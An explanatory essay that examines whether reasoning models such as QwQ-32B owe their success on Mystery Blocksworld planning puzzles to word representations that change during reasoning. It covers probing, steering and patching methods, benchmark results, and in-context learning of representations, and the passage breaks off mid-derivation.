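# Do reasoning models owe their advantage on abstract tasks to representations built during reasoning?

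## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the solver must find a legal sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another, using a hand that can hold one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with an unrelated word in place of every action and every property. In one version, "attack" means picking up a block, but the instructions don't mention this. They state only that an attack on an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", and that afterwards "pain" is true of the object and the other three facts are false. Anyone who knows the original can work out that "province" means the block has nothing on top of it, "planet" means it stands on the table, "harmony" means the hand is empty, and "pain" means the hand is holding the block.

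Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, solve such puzzles far more often than most other language models do. One explanation is that their encoding of a word like "attack" changes as they reason. Pretraining has tied the word to armies and illnesses, and the model has to connect it with lifting a block before it can plan with it. Over thousands of words of reasoning, the encoding of "attack" could shift until it is close to that of any other name for the same move. Alternatively, the model could leave the encoding unchanged and refer back to the written rule whenever the word comes up. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the encoding does shift and that the shift helps.

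### From words to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("attack" may enter as "att" and "ack"). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some scaling, as

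h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h′(ℓ) is the hidden state once the attention term has gone in. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is already there.

Every occurrence of the word "attack" in a text starts from the same vector, so any difference between the five-hundredth occurrence and the first must come from attention to the preceding text. The model's weights, which were set in training, stay fixed throughout. A meaning the model picks up mid-puzzle therefore exists only in its hidden states, and the model has to compute it again each time the word appears. Researchers usually average a word's hidden states over many occurrences and treat the average as the model's representation of that word. If the average reflects a meaning that only the current text supplies, it is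 an in-context representation.

The comparisons involve three kinds of model. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model, the ordinary chatbot, is a base model trained further on requests and good responses. A reasoning model is trained to produce long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding chains that end in correct answers) or by imitating a model that already reasons this way. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace.

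### Four claims in one

Kharlapenko and colleagues state their hypothesis cautiously, though not always equally so. In their introduction the superior performance of reasoning models on abstract tasks stems "at least partially" from an ability to build problem-specific representations during reasoning. By the conclusion it "may stem in part" from this. Their evidence comes mainly from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released with open weights in 2025. Folded into the hypothesis are four claims of rising strength:

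1. Representations change. Over a reasoning trace, the hidden states for "attack" move away from where they began.
2. They become abstract. The new encoding reflects the word's role in the puzzle and depends less on the word itself. "Attack" in one naming (a complete set of replacement words) and "illuminate" in another, which both stand for picking up, end up with similar encodings.
3. The change improves answers. With it the model solves more puzzles than it would have solved without it.
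4. The change explains why reasoning models beat other models.

A change in hidden states during reasoning is weak evidence by itself. Hidden states depend on the surrounding text, so some drift is bound to occur as the text moves from restating rules to trying out plans, whether or not that drift relates to the logic of the puzzle.

Abstraction is harder to test than it looks. Two of the four actions in the puzzle take one object ("attack Block A") and the other two take a pair ("feast Block C from Block A"), so the encodings of the verbs could be similar across namings simply because the verbs appear in the same sentence frames. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Explanations based on grammar and on the action's role in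 the puzzle belong to one such class until an experiment separates them. A good test is to compare "attack" and "succumb" (putting down), which share a frame and undo each other. If their encodings move apart, grammar alone cannot explain the change.

An encoding might also be abstract without helping the model solve puzzles, or help without being abstract, since one that worked for only a single naming would still help with puzzles in that naming. So not every item in the list depends on the one before it.

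The largest inferential step is to the claim that re-encoding explains the gap between models. A base model given the same text may re-encode "attack" much as the reasoning model does, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' own comparison makes this a serious possibility. If so, re-encoding could help both models without explaining the difference between them. The size of the effect also matters. If two models are thirty points apart and blocking the change lowers the better one's score by two points, the change helps, but most of the gap remains unexplained. The phrase "at least partially" covers both this case and one in which the change accounts for nearly all of the gap.

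### The rival explanations

Other explanations of the advantage don't require the encoding of words to change. The trace may serve as working memory: the model writes down where the blocks are, or that "attack" seems to mean lifting, and attends to the note later. Each additional token also requires another pass through all the layers, and this extra computation might help regardless of what the tokens are. A long trace also leaves room to try ten plans instead of one, and to catch an illegal move before answering. Finally, training may have added no new ability and only brought out more reliably what the base model could already do. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) makes a case of this sort.

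Most of these explanations can be true together, and alongside the claims about representations. Search and checking certainly occur. The traces that Kharlapenko and colleagues inspected by hand begin by comparing the starting position with the goal, then alternate between working backwards from the goal and trying out actions, and end with drafting and verifying a plan. A clearer encoding of the actions might make each of these steps more reliable. Better representations and search with checking would then both explain the same extra correct answers, so it would be futile to divide the credit between them into shares that add up to 100 percent.

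Written notes and re-encoding are difficult to separate. When "attack" appears late in a reasoning trace, its representation gets new content through attention to what the model has already written about attacks, so the notes may work by causing the new encoding. The idea that training only elicits an existing ability answers a different question, where the ability came from, and that ability might be the capacity to re-encode words. Extra computation is the hardest explanation to reconcile with re-encoding, at least in its pure form. If a long row of dots worked as well as a reasoning trace, the model would not need text from which it could learn what "attack" does.

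### Reading hidden states

The least invasive way to test these claims is probing, which means training a small classifier on hidden states to predict some property of the text. The simplest classifier multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant b, and takes its prediction from Wh + b. For Mystery Blocksworld, one could train a probe to identify which of the four moves a verb stands for from the verb's hidden states, then test it on namings it wasn't trained on. If the probe failed on these namings early in the trace but succeeded later, that would support the claims of change and abstraction. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare the vectors directly instead of training a classifier, but they too examine hidden states without altering them.

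Even this modest use needs controls. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, cites studies in which probes extracted much information from randomised versions of a network. It also describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe is trained again on random labels, which it can only memorise, and that accuracy is subtracted from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scored 90 percent on real labels and 85 percent on random ones, its accuracy would reflect its own ability to memorise more than what the model represents.

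A more serious problem is that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and its success does not depend on what later layers do with that information. Because the hidden state is a running sum, as in the equation above, it is likely to retain by-products of early computations that the model no longer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a clear example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but swapping those hidden states no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not show that the model isn't using a hidden state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise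 found that removing features that both a probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't, however easily a probe can decode it. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also works in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Mystery Blocksworld requires something close to this, because the model sees "attack" in a list of rules and has to use it in a plan. Probing can test whether representations change and become abstract, but not whether they are deployable or inert.

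### Changing hidden states

To find out whether a representation does any work, one has to interfere with it. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. The vector often comes from a difference of averages. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers took the average hidden state over requests that a model refuses, subtracted the average over requests that it answers, and found that they could push the model towards or away from refusing with the result. In the block puzzle, v would be the late encoding of "attack", and the experimenter would add it early in a new trace, before the model has done the work of arriving there. If accuracy rises, the vector can help.

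Even if steering helps, it may not help for the proposed reason. Any disturbance might improve performance by blurring the misleading everyday sense of "attack", so the experiment needs a random vector of the same length for comparison, and preferably also the encoding of the wrong action. A push much larger than any natural change shows what an experimenter can force on a model, but perhaps little about what the model does unaided. For this reason, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes tests at the natural scale. Because one vector may affect several features at once, Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

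*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual form of patching, in which the experimenter saves hidden states from one run, uses them to overwrite those of a second run, and watches the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If pasting a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run at the same layer and position moves the answer towards "Paris", then that hidden state carried enough information to cause the shift.

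Patching can test the claim of abstraction more strictly than probing can. An experimenter averages the model's representations of picking up over many namings. This average, the cross-naming representation, should keep the action's role while cancelling its name. The experimenter then substitutes it for the model's representation of every "attack" in a stretch of the trace where "attack" means picking up. If the model still solves puzzles, it can manage without the word's own encoding. If it does worse when the experimenter assigns the averages to the wrong actions, it must be using something specific to each role.

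All this shows sufficiency in a particular setting. It leaves open whether the model normally needs the patched state, and whether some other part of the network could do the same job. Need calls for removal. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts the part of the hidden state lying along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If subtracting the information lowers performance, that suggests the information mattered, provided the subtraction damaged nothing else. If performance doesn't drop, that proves little, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that removal destroys it, and that the effect holds on examples that weren't used to find it. It also warns that an edit can create hidden states unlike any the model produces by itself. Long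 traces add another difficulty. Successful solutions to Mystery Blocksworld typically run to 15,000 tokens or more, and the effect of editing a thousand or two of them near the start has to last until the answer.

With good controls, steering and patching can support the claim that the change in representations improves answers. Showing that it explains the gap between models takes more evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, and they insist that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Probing belongs on the bottom rung and editing hidden states on the middle one. They place the claim that a component is a key mediator of a behaviour on the top rung.

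Editing QwQ-32B's representations shows how the edit affects that model. To explain why QwQ-32B outscores another model, researchers would also need to know how well it would do if its representations didn't change during reasoning but everything else stayed the same, and how well the other model would do if its representations did change in that way. They can run both models over the same trace and compare the hidden states, transplant encodings from one model into the other if the two share an architecture, or keep the written notes and block the change in representations. Each of these methods requires access to hidden states, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. To learn what structure Google's Gemini models had picked up from a text, Lepori and colleagues had to ask the models to describe it in words.

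## What advantage do reasoning models have on abstract tasks?

Whether re-encoding explains the gap between models depends partly on how large the gap is and which models are on each side. A task is "abstract" here if the solver must work from stated rules because the familiar meanings of the words are missing or misleading. Researchers have built several such tests, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, but Kharlapenko and colleagues based their hypothesis on Mystery Blocksworld.

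### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld has four actions. The solver can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from the one beneath it, or stack a held block on another. It can lift a block only if its hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. It can stack a block only on a clear one.

In the example that Kharlapenko and colleagues put in their prompts, Block C sits on Block A, and Block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. Six moves solve it:

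| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

In the mystery version, the goal is that A "craves" C and B "craves" A, where "craves" means "is on top of". Even the grammar of the fourth step is misleading, since "overcome A from C" sounds like removing A from C but means putting A onto C.

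Planning researchers treat a state s as the set of facts that are true at that moment. In the definitions that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, use, an action a has preconditions pre(a), a set of facts add(a) that it makes true, and a set del(a) that it makes false. The action is legal if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The action "attack" requires three facts and deletes the same three, so pre and del are identical, and add contains only "pain". Renaming replaces symbols one for one, so every valid plan remains valid and keeps its length when translated. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so the two versions are equally easy for it to solve.

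A language model's drop in score therefore reflects how it handles the description. The two versions differ mainly in vocabulary, but in these prompts they also present the rules differently. The ordinary version explains them in everyday sentences ("I can only put down a block that I am holding"), while the mystery version lists the facts that each action requires and changes.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

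The PlanBench benchmark contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A program executes each proposed plan and accepts it only if every move is legal and the final state meets the goal. The benchmark also includes the same problems in two other wordings, one that uses misleading words such as "attack" and one that uses random strings of characters.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that models of the GPT-3 generation solved only about 3 percent of problems on average, even without a disguise. GPT-4 later solved 34.3 percent of the ordinary problems, 4.3 percent of those with misleading words and 2 percent of those with random strings. The PlanBench team concluded that GPT-4's success on the ordinary problems probably owed more to pattern matching than to reasoning. Further training on planning didn't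 necessarily help. A model fine-tuned to produce plans, described in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), solved none of the disguised problems. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of following the new rules.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of those with misleading words. The best regular model in their comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems, and no regular model reached 5 percent on the misleading ones. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini solved 56.6 percent of the ordinary problems and 19.1 percent of the misleading ones. o1-preview still struggled with long problems, solving only 23.6 percent of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves.

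In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they later extended to 2026 models. They generated 360 new tasks across eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the obfuscated versions, they replaced every name with a random string.

| Model | All tasks, standard (of 360) | All tasks, obfuscated (of 360) | Blocksworld, standard (of 45) | Blocksworld, obfuscated (of 45) |
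|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 percent of its score under obfuscation, and it solved 231 tasks, close to the 234 solved by the strongest conventional planner in the comparison. It needed longer reasoning to do this, sometimes up to the limit of 65,536 tokens. The best models no longer fail almost completely under obfuscation, as models did in 2023.

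In this table, only reasoning models solved any obfuscated tasks. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps with abstraction in particular, because GPT-4.1, which solved none, solved only 20 tasks even when the names were familiar. GPT-4.1 is also older than GPT-5 and the recent Geminis, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from other improvements between generations.

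Regular models don't always drop to zero when names lose their meaning, and on easier puzzles a regular model can cope fairly well. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless tokens each time. Every version used the same formal notation, so only the names changed. The success rate fell from 67.5 percent with no names replaced to 47.5 percent with half replaced and 40 percent with all replaced. With 40 problems, the margins of error are wide (roughly 26 to 55 percent for the last figure). The problems were also easy. The pool of 126 available problems had a median solution of four moves and included 15 whose goal was already met at the start.

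### The label and the advantage

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested eight models on 300 four-block puzzles, with ordinary names and with the original "attack" naming. "CoT" marks regular models prompted to write out a chain of thought, and the token counts are each model's average output length.

| Model | Blocksworld accuracy | Tokens | Mystery accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regular models* | | | | |
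| GPT-4.1 (CoT) | 92% | 556 | 18% | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 71 | 0% | 1,390 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (CoT) | 38% | 353 | 0% | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (CoT) | 40% | 760 | 2% | 1,142 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 2,387 | 8% | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% | 2,674 | 10% | 10,636 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 1,162 | 19% | 9,200 |
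| QwQ-32B | 96% | 3,633 | 35% | 16,186 |

Nemotron's accuracy figure for ordinary Blocksworld is too low, because the model often found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the checking program couldn't read. In the table, on the mystery puzzles, Nemotron kept 40 percent of its ordinary accuracy, the highest share of any model, but partly because the ordinary figure is too low. QwQ-32B kept 36 percent.

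Reasoning models don't always outperform regular models on mystery puzzles. GPT-4.1, which Kharlapenko and colleagues class as a regular model, solved about twice as many as either distilled model (the two that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning) and nearly matched Nemotron, while writing less than half as much text as any of the three. Training a model to write long chains of thought is therefore neither strictly necessary nor enough for a high score on these puzzles.

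Comparing the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models at least holds size constant. The base and instruction-tuned models scored zero, the distilled reasoning model 8 percent and QwQ-32B 35 percent. Reasoning training clearly goes with better results here, but the 27-point gap between the two reasoning models is more than three times the 8-point gap between the distilled model and the two without reasoning training. QwQ-32B also wrote almost twice as much as the distilled model, so its lead may come from the length of its traces, the quality of its training, or both.

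Part of the advantage has nothing to do with abstraction. QwQ-32B led Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by 58 points on ordinary Blocksworld, where words have their usual meanings, and by 35 points on the mystery version, which uses unfamiliar words. Its lead shrank in points, but it kept a larger share of its accuracy, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's fell to zero. Both measures are valid, but a score of zero hides how far a model is from succeeding. A model that plans badly with familiar words will also fail with unfamiliar ones, however it encodes them.

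GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B make a better pair for isolating abstraction because they plan about equally well on the ordinary puzzles, where they scored 92 and 96 percent. On the mystery puzzles, QwQ-32B scored 35 percent, 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's 18 percent. However, the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning training, and outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4.1's hidden states.

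### How much the choice of words matters

All these comparisons use one set of replacement words, or "naming". Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 more namings for their main experiments and added another five later. Excluding one naming made of random strings, QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 48 percent and averaged about 25 percent over the 14 other main namings. The original naming is therefore one of the easier ones, with an accuracy of 35 percent in the comparison of models and 33 percent in the comparison of namings.

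The actions in this table stand, in order, for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking:

| Replacement actions | QwQ-32B accuracy |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
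| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues' explanation is that related words are harder to detach from their everyday meanings. "Plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune" together suggest gardening, which has its own order of events, and the model has to disregard all of these associations at once. Mixed words such as "whisper" and "entangle" don't suggest a shared setting. This explanation fits the results for the gardening and courtroom namings, and would make sense if the model has to replace an old encoding before it can plan.

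The cooking words fit less well with the idea that false meanings are the whole problem. Unlike the gardening naming, the cooking naming extends its theme to the blocks' properties, calling them "plated" or "marinated", yet QwQ-32B still solved 27 percent. With invented words like "flixate", it solved 29 percent, fewer than with "whisper" and "banish", even though invented words have no false meanings and should be the easiest if those were the whole problem.

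Some of the worst namings may have scored poorly because their words contradict the actions they name instead. "Release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down, the reverse of their usual meanings, and in the gardening naming "plant" means lifting a block off the table. But "connect" and "disconnect" are natural names for stacking and unstacking, and they belong to a naming that scored 5 percent. There is only one naming of each kind and no independent measure of how coherent or contradictory the words are, so the scores show that vocabulary matters a great deal but not why.

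### Random strings and training data

The exception was a naming in which picking up became "tltezi" and putting down became "jchntg". QwQ-32B solved 65 percent of these puzzles with traces of about 2,000 tokens, shorter than its traces for ordinary Blocksworld. It wrote that the task was Blocksworld, matched each string to a familiar action, and then solved the puzzle. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, a 2024 evaluation of o1-preview, had predicted that a model that can chain reasoning steps should lose much less accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld if someone gave it the translation. QwQ-32B worked out the translation itself and was about twice as accurate as it was with "attack" and "feast".

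Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that QwQ-32B's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. This is plausible, since PlanBench had published versions disguised with random strings, along with code for making more. But recognizing the puzzle doesn't prove that the model had seen a disguised version, because a model that knows ordinary Blocksworld could notice that the rules have the same structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized puzzles this way even when the strings were freshly generated. For example, it identified a grid on which something pushes boxes as the puzzle game Sokoban.

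For QwQ-32B, though, structure can't be the whole explanation, because the rules have the same structure in every naming, and Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no such recognition in its traces for the other namings. Something about the random strings seems to have prompted the recognition, as one would expect if the model had seen planning puzzles with random-string names before. Earlier models show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 did worse with random strings than with misleading words, and so did o1-preview, at 37.3 against 52.8 percent, although Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format for o1-preview's random-string test.

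Recognising the domain doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in general. It consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never identified the other four. According to the published counts, obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it relied mainly on recalling familiar domains, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

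Kharlapenko and colleagues leave the random-string naming out of their analysis of hidden states because a model that translates at once skips the process they want to study. The "attack" naming, which they keep, has also been public for years. QwQ-32B solved fewer puzzles with it than with two of the namings the researchers invented, so prior exposure probably didn't inflate that score much. A model could still draw on something it remembers without mentioning it in the trace, and nobody outside the Qwen team can rule this out without the training data.

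### Two different gaps

These results contain two gaps that are easy to confuse. On the same puzzles with the same words, QwQ-32B solves 35 percent and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves none. QwQ-32B's own score also varies with the words used, from 96 percent with ordinary names to 48 percent with the real-word disguise it handles best and 5 percent with the one it handles worst.

The weights are the same on both sides of the within-model gap, so the cause must lie in how the model processes different words and in the text it then writes about them. Re-encoding could be the cause, because some everyday meanings may be harder to displace than others. Experiments that edit QwQ-32B's hidden states, including the steering that raised its accuracy by a few points, are directly relevant to this gap.

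The two Qwen models differ in their weights and in the amount of text they generate, about 1,500 tokens against 16,000. So re-encoding might explain none of the 35-point gap between them, even if it accounted for most of the 43-point gap between QwQ-32B's best and worst real-word namings.

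## Do language models build new representations from context?

To give "attack" a new encoding in the middle of a puzzle, a model has to build that encoding from its context, with its weights fixed. This ability is hard to isolate in a planning puzzle, because the model is also searching for moves and checking them. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler task, with no instructions and no reasoning trace. Its main model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is a base model, so its behaviour did not come from reasoning training.

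### Words on a hidden grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and recorded the word at each stop. The model was given only the resulting string of words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and had to predict the next one. Any neighbour of the current word is a valid answer, so accuracy is the total probability the model gives to the neighbours. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 19 percent.

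The researchers averaged each word's hidden states at a given layer over the latest 50 tokens. Each average consists of thousands of numbers, so they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the averages varied most, and plotted them along the first two of these, the first two principal components. At layer 26 of 32, the 16 averages formed a recognisable grid with neighbouring words side by side, but only once the model had read enough text.

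The same thing happened when the words were arranged in a ring and the model saw random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the picture, as they were in the ring. Park and colleagues found similar layouts in other Llama and Gemma models. Lepori and colleagues also reproduced the effect, but found that models often couldn't use such a layout for a new task.

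Most of these words had no strong prior connection, but language models already arrange the days of the week in a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring in which no day was next to the day before or after it. The first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, so the calendar order still accounted for more of the difference between days than the new order did.

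The model nevertheless learned the new ring. Its predictions followed the calendar at first, soon stopped, and then shifted towards the new neighbours as the context included more pairs. A new meaning can therefore guide predictions without displacing the old one. If "attack" behaves like "Monday", the model could plan correctly with the new meaning while the military sense remains the larger part of the word's encoding.

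### Measuring the layout

Pictures can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated a number, the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average hidden state for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The sum runs over all pairs of words, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar encodings.

Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, bird, car, drum, and back to apple. Their vectors a, b, c and d start with length 1 and at right angles to one another, as unrelated vectors with thousands of entries roughly are. The squared distance between any two is then 1 + 1 = 2. The squared distances for all six pairs add up to 12, and the four neighbouring pairs account for 8 of that, or two thirds.

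Now suppose the vectors form a flat square in ring order, with sides of length 1. The four neighbouring pairs are the sides, each with a squared distance of 1. The two remaining pairs, apple with car and bird with drum, are the diagonals, each with a squared distance of 2. Neighbours account for 4 of the total squared distance of 8, or half. No arrangement of four points can bring the share below half, because the squared sides of a four-sided figure always add up to at least as much as its squared diagonals.

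The share is a safer measure than the raw energy, which would also fall to zero if all four vectors shrank to a single point. Park and colleagues instead addressed this problem by rescaling the vectors to a fixed spread and measuring again, which gave noisier but similar results.

The energy in Llama's hidden states fell as the text grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model gets the structure right first and that this reorganisation allows it to predict well. They also suggested that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy arrangement. In support, they proved that if a set of vectors minimises the energy without collapsing, its first two principal components reproduce a standard way of drawing the graph (the network of words and links). On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the measured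 components and that drawing was 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

The theorem describes what energy-minimising vectors would look like, but it doesn't show whether the model minimises anything, since another process could produce the same layout. The timing doesn't establish a cause either, because a side effect can appear before the result it accompanies.

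### Solving the task by copying

Arditi (2026) proposes such a process in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Each layer's attention is made up of units called heads, and each head selects which earlier tokens to read in its own way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had described a circuit in which two kinds of head together continue a pattern that has occurred before.

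Suppose a text contains "apple bird" and later repeats "apple". A previous-token head copies information about the first "apple" into the hidden state for "bird". At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer attends to "bird" because its hidden state carries this information, and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. The circuit works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

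In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so this kind of copying always gives a valid answer. As the text gets longer, the circuit finds more of the neighbours and can spread probability across them without representing the grid as a whole.

To test whether Llama relies on such circuits, Arditi ranked its 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random sequences. He then ablated the highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero and reran the four-by-four grid task.

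| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

These heads clearly account for much of the model's accuracy. But an accuracy of 0.40 is still about twice chance, and the model kept improving as the text grew even without its top 32 induction heads. The remaining accuracy might come from lower-ranked induction heads or from some other method, and the ablation can't distinguish between the two.

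### How mixing neighbours produces a map

Copying explains the answers but not the picture, which Arditi proposes comes from the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the word before "bird" is always one of its neighbours, so a previous-token head adds some of that neighbour's vector to the hidden state for "bird". Averaged over many occurrences, the hidden state for "bird" becomes its own vector plus a blend of its neighbours' vectors.

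In the ring of four, every word has two neighbours, and the rule adds half of each:

a′ = a + ½b + ½d

b′ = b + ½a + ½c

c′ = c + ½b + ½d

d′ = d + ½a + ½c

Apple and car have the same two neighbours, so they receive the same addition and the difference between them stays at a − c, with a squared length of 2. The same goes for bird and drum. For apple and bird, which are neighbours, the difference becomes

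a′ − b′ = ½(a − b − c + d)

and its squared length is 4 × ¼ = 1, half of what it was. The other three neighbouring pairs give the same result. All four sides now have length 1 and both diagonals have length √2, so the words form exactly the square described above, and the neighbours' share of the total has dropped from two thirds to a half. One round of addition did this without any search for a good arrangement.

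The effect is less perfect on larger graphs but still strong. Arditi gave each of the 16 grid words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, and PCA showed a shapeless cloud. After one round of mixing, PCA showed a clear four-by-four grid. Llama's hidden states show signs of the same process. The hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word just before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

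The toy model leaves out a great deal, including how real heads transform what they copy and how the network mixes words over many layers. Arditi also acknowledges that his account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads operate from the beginning of the text.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may help explain this. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. In the theory, a word's hidden states settle towards a common vector as the text grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k at position k. Each further layer then blends the settled vectors of neighbouring words. Repeated blending weakens patterns that change sharply from one neighbour to the next and preserves those that change smoothly across the graph. In the ring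 of four, the sharp pattern alternates between plus and minus around the ring. The four original vectors form a tetrahedron, and removing the alternating pattern flattens it into the square.

On this view, the energy falls because the sharp patterns fade, and the model doesn't need to search for a way to minimise it. The theory may also explain why a word's everyday meaning fades from the layout, since that meaning varies between neighbours independently of the grid. Its main weakness is that Yang and colleagues assume the attention patterns instead of deriving them from how the model works, although they report that the types they assume cover more than 70 percent of Llama's attention.

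### Did the original study already rule out copying?

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. They imagined a model that gives a perfect answer if the current word has already appeared in the text and fails completely if it hasn't. If each of n words is equally likely at every position, the probability that a given word has appeared within l tokens is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

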